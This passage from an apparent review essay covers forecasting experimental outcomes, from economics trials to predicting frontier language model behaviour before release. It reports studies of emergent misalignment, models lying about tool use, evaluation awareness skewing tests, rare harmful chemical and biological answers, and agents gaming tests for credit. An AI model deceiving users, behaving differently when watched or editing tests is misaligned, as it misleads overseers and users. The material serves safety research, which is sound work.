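Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models to predict the size of each effect from the public plans economists had registered for their studies. She used only papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. One AI model wrote the questions from the plans and another checked them, without seeing the results. Reviews that did not use the forecasts then excluded more than half of the possible questions, mostly because the paper had not reported quite what the plan described.

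This left 862 questions from 21 papers for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.8 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Most effects in such studies are small, however, so a forecaster can get close by always predicting zero. That strategy gives a mean squared error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers gives 0.035. Astra's was 0.021, which is 47% lower than the first and 39% lower than the second.

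Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the experiments' results. A study with few participants may report an effect of 0.2 when the true effect is 0.1, which would make a perfect forecast of 0.1 look wrong. Vivalt estimated this noise for the 538 questions with a known standard error and subtracted it from the forecast error. After this correction, Astra's error was 0.0145, 62% lower than the 0.0383 from always predicting zero.

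The models also estimated their own uncertainty better than the platform's forecasters did. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the models' ranges did so about that often. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a reader could tell which to trust less. Forecasts were more accurate when the study's plan was longer.

Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same effects, so her results can't show whether experts would have done worse. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarises earlier work in which GPT-4 often predicted the results of social-science experiments more reliably than human experts. It also mentions blind spots in models' forecasts of economic field experiments, particularly those involving gender, ethnicity or social norms.

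Social experiments may be unusually easy to forecast. Many of them test a variation of a treatment that others have tried, in a population that others have studied. Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that only modestly changes their expectations, and suggests more ambitious projects. Forecasts of such projects' results would probably be less accurate.

### Which research idea will work?

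AI researchers also need to predict experimental results, because they don't have the resources to try every idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), forecasters compare two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. They predict which one wins on more of the benchmarks (standard tests), with at least three benchmarks per question. The methods and the answers come from conference papers.

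Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The pairs covered five topics, with five experts to each topic, and an expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority view was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, so the experts were not choosing at random, but their shared ideas about what would work did not make them more accurate.

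The researchers also picked the most accurate expert on each topic, and these five together got 60.0% right. Selecting people by their results inflates their score, so this is no evidence of skill. If five people each guessed nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts tended to agree, which makes it harder for one to outscore the others by luck, so the proper comparison is somewhat lower than 69%.

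Wen's team also built a forecasting system by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and giving it summaries of related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so this small test alone is weak evidence. The system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is too high to be luck, but the experts did not answer those questions.

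Without the special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. Wen and colleagues describe results like this as no better than guessing, but their scoring makes that hard to tell. They asked every question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted an inconsistent pair of answers as wrong. Random answers would be right both times only 25% of the time, while always picking the longer description might score 50% without any understanding. GPT-4.1's score could therefore reflect either a little knowledge or a consistent but useless way of choosing.

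Training on published papers might also teach a system to recognise winning ideas by how they are described. Wen's team tested for this by, for example, adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and the system did well on these tests. They also tried it on 35 ideas from an unpublished project, some proposed by an AI system, and it was right 63.6% of the time. With so few ideas, the true accuracy could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

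### Predicting the score of an experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked language models to predict the exact scores of experiments, rather than which of two ideas would do better. TasteVal is a benchmark for the ability to choose good experiments. A human expert or an AI model proposes one experiment after another on a machine-learning problem, and a separate AI agent carries them out. The researchers took 1,173 of these experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. For each one, they showed a model its description, together with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores.

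To compare errors across tasks, they divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If scores had been changing by 0.04 per experiment, a prediction that missed by 0.02 would count as an error of 0.5. They capped errors at 2 so that a few very large ones would not dominate the average.

Two simple rules serve as baselines. Predicting the last score again gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. No method can reach zero error, because the same experiment produces a slightly different score on each run. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that a forecaster who knew every true average would still have an error of 0.211. The lowest possible error is probably higher, because they did not measure how much the results depend on the way the agent writes the code.

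Models have an error of about 0.41, so they have closed half of the gap between repeating the last score and this limit, or a little over 40% if the gap is measured from the better of the two simple rules. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continued, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

The same models have improved much faster at choosing experiments. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempts to reach the same results, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A system can apparently become very good at choosing the next experiment while remaining mediocre at predicting its exact score.

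Better predictions might still help. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, that had to keep thinking between experiments. Before a run, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, which could explain any gain.

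### A trial that forecasters got wrong together

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI before a random draw determined whether they could use AI for that task. The researchers also described the trial to outside experts and asked them to predict the result.

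| Source of the estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
| The developers, estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but all the estimates fall well outside that range. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time.

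The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which a developer never sees directly because she does each task only once.

Asking 88 experts did not solve the problem, since they mostly erred in the same direction. Money did not solve it either. METR offered most of them

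max(0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − forecast)²)),

where the answer is the time without AI divided by the time with it. The true answer was about 1/1.19 = 0.84. An expert who expected AI to cut the time by 38% would have answered 1/0.62 = 1.61 and received about $20 instead of $50. This is a real penalty, though a small one for a professional.

The forecasts for this trial were badly wrong, but they all concerned one outcome. We learn less about experts when 88 people misjudge the same experiment than when each misjudges a different one. Becker and colleagues also warn that the slowdown partly reflects the setting, since the developers were working on large, mature projects that they knew extremely well.

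The result also did not last long. In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with newer tools, and METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI. For 47 new developers the reduction was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for this reason. The experiment therefore often missed the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true reduction was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

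A prediction in early 2025 that AI would save such developers about 20% of their time was wrong that spring, but may have been roughly right a year later. The developers also seem to have had some ability to predict which tasks AI would speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up over the whole second experiment, but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

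In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. On one version of the question, the median was 2 times for March 2026 and the forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Nobody measured the true figures, and METR is cautious about the answers because developers in its first trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

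METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, and METR weakly favours the view that this made their answers more realistic. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. Telling these explanations apart would require a second measurement of the same people.

### A survey before the announcement

In METR's trial, the forecasters answered before anyone knew the result. Owain Evans and his colleagues did something slightly different when they discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans gives the example of a helpful model that learns to write code with security holes without telling the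 user. The model then deceives people, gives malicious advice and sometimes praises the Nazis.

Evans says his team ran "a little survey" asking people to predict the result, without revealing that the team already had a surprising one. The respondents did not expect it, and Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about their follow-up research, Ed and Anna write that experts' answers before publication showed the effect to be "highly unexpected".

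The survey is better evidence than someone's memory of being surprised, because the respondents didn't know the outcome, so hindsight couldn't affect their answers. But neither account of the survey gives the number of respondents, the wording of the questions or any probabilities. The team also ran the survey after getting a surprising result, so, like a collection of anecdotes, it can't show how often experts are wrong about experiments of this kind.

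The wording of the question could have greatly affected the answers. People may never think of political extremism when asked an open question about the effects of training on insecure code, but they may take the question "Will the model praise Nazis?" as a hint.

The right answer also depends on the model and on how much bad behaviour counts as an effect. Evans reports that training on insecure code affected GPT-4o much more than weaker models. Ed and Anna note that it made one open model, Qwen-Coder-32B, give misaligned answers only 6% of the time and had no such effect on the ordinary chat version of that model. With other training data, such as bad medical advice, they raised the rate to as much as 40%. A forecaster who expected insecure code to have little effect would have been wrong about GPT-4o but nearly right about some weaker models.

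Evans now suggests, as a partial explanation, that a model may adopt a generally malicious character more easily than one that is malicious only when it writes Python, because hardly any text describes such an odd character. A commenter on Ed and Anna's post goes further and argues that the effect needs no special explanation, because models extend whatever they learn to related situations. Both arguments sound reasonable, but they were made after the result was known. The commenter also made some predictions that experiments could still confirm or refute, for example that this kind of training would rarely get a model to answer questions it normally refuses.

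### Forecasting a simulated world

The forecasters in these studies predicted experiments on people, programmers or single AI models, but in *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked AI systems to predict a simulated agent population. They used Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technologies, negotiate and fight. Fixed rules control the players. The forecaster receives a report on a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's money, cities and technologies, and then answers questions about later turns. For example, it might have to predict how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240, or whether that number will exceed 25.

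The researchers generated 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, at seven points from turn 90 to turn 270. Among the nine language models they compared in detail, Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The models were less accurate about later turns. The average Brier score of the nine models was 0.205 for turn 90, but 0.287 for turn 210 and 0.264 for turn 270. On questions about quantities, the average error was nearly five times as large for turn 270 as for turn 90. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had not misread the reports.

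Lee and colleagues cite another analysis that points to overconfidence. A model gave treasuries only a 10% chance of falling below certain amounts, but at the last two dates about half of them did. The ranges in Vivalt's study were much more accurate, containing the results about as often as they should. The effect of an economic programme is seldom far from zero, while a civilisation can collapse. In one of the games, two of the five civilisations held no territory by turn 60. A forecast that extends the trend of a growing treasury will be far too high if the civilisation loses a war or spends the money.

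Even the best score is hard to interpret. If a third of the events happened, someone who knew only that rate could answer 33% every time and score 0.22, the same as GPT-5.1. The questions also come from only 11 games, with more than 400 per game, so a single war could settle many of them at once. Newer models may do better, since general capability correlated moderately with score.

Ten people took part in a pilot with 24 of the questions about quantities. Their average forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly over all possible ranges. Lee and colleagues treat the pilot only as a check that people can do the task.

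Magistrali and Shani predicted their groups of language-model agents far more accurately than the models in ForecastBench-Sim predicted Freeciv. But they had first measured how their agents respond to one another, and they forecast an average over several runs. The models had a description of one game and had to predict how that game would continue. Freeciv's players also follow fixed rules, so the models' scores may not apply to agents that learn or adapt to each other.

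In a simulation, unlike in the real world, researchers can test forecasts about what would happen if one thing were different. In two pilots, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, either gave a civilisation 500 gold or made it a republic, and let the altered game run to score forecasts of the change's effects.

They also suggest rerunning each game many times from turn 60 with different random numbers, and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs. Suppose a civilisation survives in 70 of 100 reruns. The best possible forecast is then 70%, but its expected Brier score against a single game is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Until somebody reruns the games, we can't tell how much of GPT-5.1's score of 0.220 comes from poor forecasting and how much from chance events in Freeciv.

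## Can a frontier model's behaviour be forecast before training or release?

Researchers can rerun a game of Freeciv a hundred times from the same turn, but a company usually trains a frontier model only once. The company would still like to know beforehand how capable the model will be, usually measured by scores on standard tests, and what tendencies it will have, such as how readily it will flatter users or lie about its work. The company also has to consider behaviour too rare for ordinary tests to show, because a model that answers billions of requests may still produce it.

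### Capabilities

Overall capability has followed smoother trends than particular behaviours have. Before the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" improvement, although the tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reported that the model's ability to speed up the company's own AI research was also "in line with current trends". But Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low because of specific, recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

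Averaging explains part of the difference. Suppose a test has 400 independent tasks and a new model has an even chance of solving each. Its score will have a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points, so 45% to 55% is a safe forecast, but nobody can predict the result of a given task better than a coin toss would. Real tasks are not independent, so real scores vary more. Forecasting whether a model will deceive users is more like forecasting the result of a single task than the total score.

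### Reading the training data

Developers often change a model's tendencies by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The effects can surprise experts, as emergent misalignment did. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system can predict these effects by reading the examples before anyone trains on them.

Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common. The researchers built more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. Ten datasets each contained one kind of bad behaviour in one field, and six contained only harmless questions and answers. The other 16 came from two real training collections,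 and most had bad examples mixed in.

To find out which failures emerged, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure. In one question, a user suggests putting all his savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic option praises his instinct. A failure counted as emergent if the model chose the bad options significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless training usually causes.

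Their forecasting system starts with an AI auditor, which searches the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. Another AI reads the report and scores how consistently the data pushes towards each failure. The system then combines four numbers:

- α, how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- γ, how consistently the data pushes towards this failure;
- B, the dataset's highest such score for any failure;
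- b, how often the model already chose the bad options before fine-tuning.

The forecast is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b.

The researchers fitted the weights w on 12 weaker models, then tested the system on 426 questions about the five strongest models and held-out datasets. The table includes AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure emerged than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5.

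| Forecaster | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' system | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Inkling, an open model trained on earlier answers | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling without that training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Answering 22% every time | 0.500 | 0.172 |

The failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases, and the last row shows the result of forecasting that same probability for every case. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the full system, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that this constant forecast would have scored better. The full system's Brier score is 22% lower than the constant forecast's, a moderate improvement.

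Frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448. These models were less capable than the frontier forecasters, so they may be poor at forecasting in general.

On a set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the system predicted about 70% of cases correctly. Suppose it is equally accurate for both outcomes, and a developer uses it on 100 cases, 22 of which will produce failures. It would catch about 15 of the failures, miss seven and raise 23 false alarms. That would help the developer decide which datasets to inspect first, but not whether a dataset is safe.

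The fitted formula depends almost entirely on B, which is the same for every failure. The system is therefore better at identifying data that will make a model worse in some way (a class prediction) than at predicting which failure the data will cause (an instance prediction).

A model's answers on a multiple-choice test may also differ from its behaviour in conversation. Chen and colleagues used the system's signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually chose fewer bad options. But when an automated auditor held long conversations with one of them, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which frontier developers also use.

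### How one trait affects another

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, asked how training a model to strengthen one trait affects its other traits. They strengthened 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, one at a time in three models. They used four methods: instructions, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with an AI judge's score as the reward. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one.

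They then compared ways of predicting these side effects, using rank correlation to score each method. A score of 1 means the method put the effects of fine-tuning in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than random.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
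| The average effect of training the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from a description of the experiment | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
| The reverse experiment, training the second trait and measuring the first | 0.18 |

The third method ignores which trait the researchers were training, yet it did much better than Claude. It works because almost any kind of fine-tuning tended to change a given model in the same direction. Qwen3.5-9B tended to move back towards the version that existed before its developer trained it to be an assistant. A forecaster should therefore ask what fine-tuning usually does to the model before considering what the trait means.

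Predicting the effect of fine-tuning from the meaning of the trait being trained can even get the direction wrong. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient increased its tendency towards self-preservation.

The best method in the table uses results from the same experiment on other models, which Claude did not have. A frontier developer could do something similar by trying its planned training on smaller models first. Chen and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Language models that saw how weaker models had turned out after the same fine-tuning made less accurate forecasts than the researchers' own system. But Chen and colleagues asked for yes-or-no forecasts about stronger models, whereas Hunter and colleagues measured only whether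 the effects were in the right order.

Results from one training method also transfer poorly to another. The side effects of reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and trait only once, so their results don't show how much the side effects would vary between repeat runs.

Other researchers tried to train a model to predict how it would generalise from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on slightly bad advice about different subjects, such as careers, and recorded how each copy answered questions about other subjects, such as finance. They then trained the original model to give the same answers when it saw the bad advice only in its prompt. A model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learned to do this for new subjects and beat every baseline.

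A model with 0.5 billion parameters did worse than a baseline that ignored which subject a copy had trained on. But the subject hardly affected how the small copies behaved, so there was little to predict. The success with the larger model is modest, because anyone who has seen a few examples can guess that bad advice about careers leads to bad advice about money. The researchers wanted to test surprising cases, but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

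### Simulating a release

A developer can test a trained model on realistic requests before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of failure in these replies, and the rate of each became the forecast. After release, the researchers counted the same failures in the new model's real conversations.

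The researchers registered forecasts and scoring rules for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. On 20 April, after the release, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation, and they first looked at the outcomes the next day. The main results use the April forecasts, which were made before the researchers saw the outcomes but too late to help a developer decide whether to release the model.

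One of the best forecasts concerned lying about tools, for example by inventing search results. The previous model had done this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser and behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better guess.

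Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a standard safety test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a failure had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 changes (92%), and the standard test seven (54%). Nine of the cases came from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed afterwards. For the other four, from GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted every direction correctly and the standard test predicted two.

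The simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of a forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model, although the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. The scoring rule gives much more weight to common failures, so a few of them decide the result. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while leaving out lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

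The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This result is of limited use to a developer, who doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

Some of the errors may be fixable. GPT-5.4 failed at different rates in the simulation than in real use, even when the researchers ran it on its own real conversations, so the simulated environment itself was causing errors. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Tools are especially hard to simulate, because a search or a command may give a different result later. In a separate experiment with coding agents, another AI imitated the tools' responses, using records of past responses and a copy of the original code. A judge then mistook the simulated work for the real work about half the time, as it would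 have by guessing.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. After release, the same failure might occur every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

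Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question they nearly always refuse may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of this for each query in a test. They found that the probability for the most dangerous query rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If we write it as 10^(−x), then

x = C × n^(−k),

where n is the number of queries, and C and k are constants estimated from the most dangerous queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies x by the same factor.

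In a made-up example, a tester measures 1,000 queries. The most dangerous one in a thousand has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, so x = 3. The most dangerous one in a hundred has a 0.01% chance, so x = 4. The factor is 3/4, which gives the last two rows of this table:

| Number of queries | x | Chance of a harmful answer to the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
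| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the chance for the most dangerous of the 1,000 queries were really 0.2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. The real method reduces this problem by fitting the line to the ten most dangerous queries, but ten is still a small number.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, intended to make a model explain how to produce it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be good enough to warn a developer, but at that accuracy the true value behind a forecast of 2% could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence,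 which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

The researchers also assumed that the test queries and later queries came from the same source. Real attackers learn which queries work and adjust theirs, as the contestants in Axelrod's second tournament changed their strategies after reading about the first. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and forecasts for real use may need to extrapolate much further.

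Measuring such small probabilities takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, a method that needs fewer. The researchers alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of one. Developers still can't use this method to predict what people will ask after release.

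### When the model recognises the test

Like Ofria's digital organisms, language models can recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rates of test recognition for simulated conversations were much closer to those for real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on each of the three measures.

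The more a model changes its behaviour when it suspects a test, the more test recognition distorts a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 95% of test cases, tests will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%. If it is suspicious in only 5% of cases in real use, the real rate will be 0.955%, more than six times as high. A model could also behave worse when it suspects a test, perhaps because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and then the test would overstate the risk.

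Anthropic said in November 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Counting such remarks probably understates how often the model suspects a test, because Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested.

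Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. In 43% of the audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a forecast as in the example above.

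### What carries over from simulated populations

Replicates were the most dependable basis for forecasts in simulated populations. A developer can collect replicates of a finished model's answers by giving it the same prompt thousands of times, as Jones and colleagues did, but these don't show how a second training run would have turned out. For forecasts before training, the nearest substitutes for repeated training runs are smaller models and earlier versions.

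Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with previous Claude models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. That experience can't support much confidence by itself. Even if ten previous models had all been free of such misalignment, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of having it. Ten related models are also not independent trials, and the company can't be certain that all of them were free of it. Anthropic offers other arguments, including its own tests, and acknowledges that tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

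Interaction between agents is harder to include in a forecast. Williams and colleagues simulated one reply at a time in a conversation between one user and one model. Deployed agents increasingly interact with other agents, and the groups that judged security alerts showed that a model's answers in a group can differ greatly from its answers alone. A developer could run groups of its new model before release, since this costs far less than training it. But the model will also interact with other companies' models, including some that don't exist yet, and Grok and Gemini agents behaved differently in Emergence AI's mixed town than they did with agents running the same model.

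In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment was low. They relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will weaken if capabilities keep improving on trend. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

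## How should predictions be collected before an experiment, and what would they add?

METR's reviewers could judge the arguments in Anthropic's risk report, but a good argument made after the tests doesn't show how well a company understood its model before them. Finding that out requires recording what people expect before the tests and comparing it with the results. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) observe in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers often judge a result by how surprising it is, yet have no systematic way of recording what scientists thought beforehand.

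To illustrate such a record, suppose a developer wants to know how its new model behaves in a team. It plans a simulation in which eight agents running on the model share a queue of programming tasks and a fixed amount of computing time. An agent earns credit for each task it marks as finished if another agent approves the work. The developer has run this test 20 times with its previous model and plans 20 runs with the new one.

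### Writing the questions

Forecasters need to know the prompts, the rules for earning credit, the length of a run, the number of replicates and the previous model's results. Details that seem minor can decide the outcome, as the walls did in hide-and-seek. The developer should write this description before anyone runs the new model, because a writer who knows the result may unintentionally hint at it. Evans's team already had its result when it surveyed people about emergent misalignment.

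Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* reports that surveys on the Social Science Prediction Platform take 5 to 15 minutes. A survey that fully described eight agents with long prompts would probably take longer.

The survey begins with an open question: how will the agents get credit in ways the developer doesn't want? It shows no options at this point, because a list would give forecasters ideas they might not have had. The developer then turns the three most common answers into options and adds two more, so that the list covers every possibility:

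- An agent marks a task as finished although the task's tests fail.
- An agent uses computing time that belongs to another agent.
- An agent edits the tests.
- An agent breaks the rules in some other way.
- No agent breaks the rules.

Each replicate is classified by its first confirmed violation, so exactly one of the five outcomes occurs. The developer also has to define "confirmed". In Emergence AI's mixed town, the researchers could confirm fewer than half of the lies their classifier flagged, so a question about "the number of lies" would have had two very different answers. Here, two people who have not seen the forecasts could read the logs and classify each run, and a third could settle disagreements.

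Forecasters give a probability to "some other way" as well as to the named violations. This makes them estimate how much their list leaves out, which experimenters rarely do.

### Collecting and combining the answers

Conservation researchers use a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* sets out the steps. The organiser recruits a diverse group of experts. Each expert studies the problem alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate. The organiser combines the estimates, gives each expert feedback and leads a discussion. The experts then make second anonymous estimates, which the organiser combines into the final forecast.

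*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends the procedure as a way to improve accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Nobody knew the answers at the time, as in a forecast of an experiment. But 14 events on one reef are a small sample, and ecologists may know more about reefs than anyone knows about a new model.

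The private first estimate matters because people who hear one another's views tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

If ten forecasters make independent errors, the error of their average is typically 32% as large as that of a single forecaster. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 74%, and adding 90 similar forecasters lowers it only to 71%. A developer would therefore gain more from a few people who think differently than from many who have read the same papers. These figures also exclude any error that all the forecasters share, such as the optimism of METR's 88 experts about AI tools.

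Discussion can still help, because a forecaster may have misread a question or know something the others don't. The developer can find out whether it helped by keeping the estimates from before and after the discussion and scoring both sets.

Before it sees the results, the team must also choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 63%. Their mean is 20% and their median is 10%. If the event happens, the mean has the better Brier score, 0.64 against 0.81. If it doesn't, the median does, with 0.01 against 0.04. A team that chose afterwards could always report whichever scored better.

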